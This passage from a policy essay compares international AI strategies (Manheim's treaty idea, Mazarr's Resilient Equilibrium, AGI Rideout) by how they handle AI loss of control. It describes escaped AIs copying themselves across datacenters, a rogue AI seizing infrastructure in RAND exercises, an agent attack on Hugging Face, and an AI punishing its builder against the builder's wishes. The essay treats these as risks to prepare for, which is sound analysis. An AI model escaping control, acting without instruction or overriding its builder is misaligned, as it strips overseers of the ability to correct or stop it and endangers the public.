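A builder confident of its AI's obedience would still cheat, and a state seeking dominance would try to train its AI to obey. Manheim replies that an AI indifferent to commitments would be untrustworthy, and therefore disastrous for its creators too. Some governments would doubt that, since they already rely on soldiers and officials who follow orders without judging the treaties behind those orders.

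Manheim also concedes that a badly aligned AI might not care about the agreement, though he thinks this makes building one even more foolish. His proposal can discourage a state from taking the risk, but does nothing once an AI has escaped. He does not discuss a further difficulty, which is that an AI that punished its builder against the builder's wishes would already be out of the builder's control, even if it acted justly. States would have to want an AI they could not fully command, which is what many people who worry about loss of control fear. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives "at least marginally", and says it would not be enough to ensure safety.

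### Mutual restraint

Mazarr calls his alternative to MAIM "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, instead of threatening to do so as under MAIM. Each would gather as much intelligence as possible about the other's programmes, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its society to withstand harm from AI. He regards this preparation, which includes work on alignment and control, as the centrepiece.

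His case depends on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive unevenly and through "a thousand incremental steps". He argues that in fields such as biology and strategic decision-making, cause and effect are too tangled for greater intelligence to bring quick results, and that elsewhere discoveries must still be tested and goods manufactured. If so, no single moment would offer total dominance, and no one would have a good reason to attack preventively. He expects instead a growing series of "serious but discrete perils", such as a terrorist's engineered pathogen or an AI model that causes harm without anyone's instruction.

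Mazarr therefore treats loss of control as something to detect early and absorb. The attack on Hugging Face fits his description, since it did real damage and OpenAI contained the agents. A series of such incidents would also teach governments what to prepare for. But the promise of restraint he describes has no exception for a project about to lose control of a much more capable system. If he is wrong about gradual progress, a state that kept the promise would have given up sabotage when it might be the only remedy fast enough to help. The two governments could add an exception for emergencies that both recognised, but they would need to agree on what counts as one.

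Keeping level in AI also makes restraint harder, because countries that invest to avoid falling behind have a reason to match each other's riskiest methods. His plan relies on domestic work on alignment and control to prevent this.

### AGI Rideout

Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy called AGI Rideout, inspired by how the superpowers' nuclear rivalry became more stable during the Cold War. The United States would make its AI industry hard to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing, AI-enabled weapons. It could then survive a period in which a rival was ahead, without having to attack first. The strategy would not try to win the race or restrict the pace of progress.

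Their abstract does not mention loss of control. Its aim of avoiding "strategic disaster on the path toward AGI", whatever course that path takes, is broad enough to include that risk, but the measures it lists concern conflict with an adversary and the continuity of American progress. AGI Rideout addresses the fear of dominance, and whether it would also help against an escaped AI is a separate question.

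### Riding out a rival's escaped AI

A secure nuclear force lets a country survive a rival's lead in AI because the rival is a government with cities, an economy and leaders who want to live. However good its AI, that government has to consider retaliation. Nuclear weapons are of little use against an escaped AI, which may have no territory to lose and could have copies running in datacenters across many countries, including the one trying to defend itself. A missile fired at the place where the AI began would mainly hurt the people who had lost control of it.

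Some defences help in both cases. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which a rogue AI had taken control of robots, drones, and water and power systems. Participants wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan in place before such a crisis. Tougher power and water systems would be just as useful against Chinese hackers. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), also from RAND, emphasises earlier steps, such as better protection of model weights and a stronger safety culture among developers. A country can take those steps in its own laboratories but can't make a rival take them.

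Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control of an escaped AI would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be impossible. For impossible cases, he recommends investing immediately in resilience to limit what an AI could attack, because no later response could restore control.

Suppose that 90% of serious escapes are recoverable and cause 20 units of harm each, while the other 10% are irreversible and cause 100. The expected harm of an escape is then 28. If preparation cuts the harm of recoverable escapes by three quarters, the expected harm falls to 14.5. Irreversible escapes account for 10 of that, which further work on recovery could not reduce. If preparation also halved the share of irreversible escapes, by giving the AI less to attack, the total would fall to just under 10. In this example resilience greatly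 reduces the expected harm, but a state that feared extinction would still want someone to prevent the escape.

Countries have a selfish reason to prepare for accidents they can survive. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" in complex technological systems, and argues that a well-prepared country could overtake the early leader. Suppose one country gains 5% a year from AI and loses 2% to accidents, while another gains 4.5% and loses 1%. If they began equally rich, the second would be about 16% richer after 30 years. This argument could persuade governments that reject any talk of extinction, but it doesn't apply to an accident that ends the competition.

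Withstanding a rival's escaped AI would also require the rival's help. The defenders would need to know how the system worked, what it could do and where it had been running, and only its builder could tell them quickly. No state expects such help from a rival that is using its AI to gain dominance. If the escaped AI was still confined to a few datacenters, the fastest remedy might be to destroy them. A foreign state that had spent years preparing to sabotage the project might be well equipped to do that, but the builder would have to be willing to ask it to.
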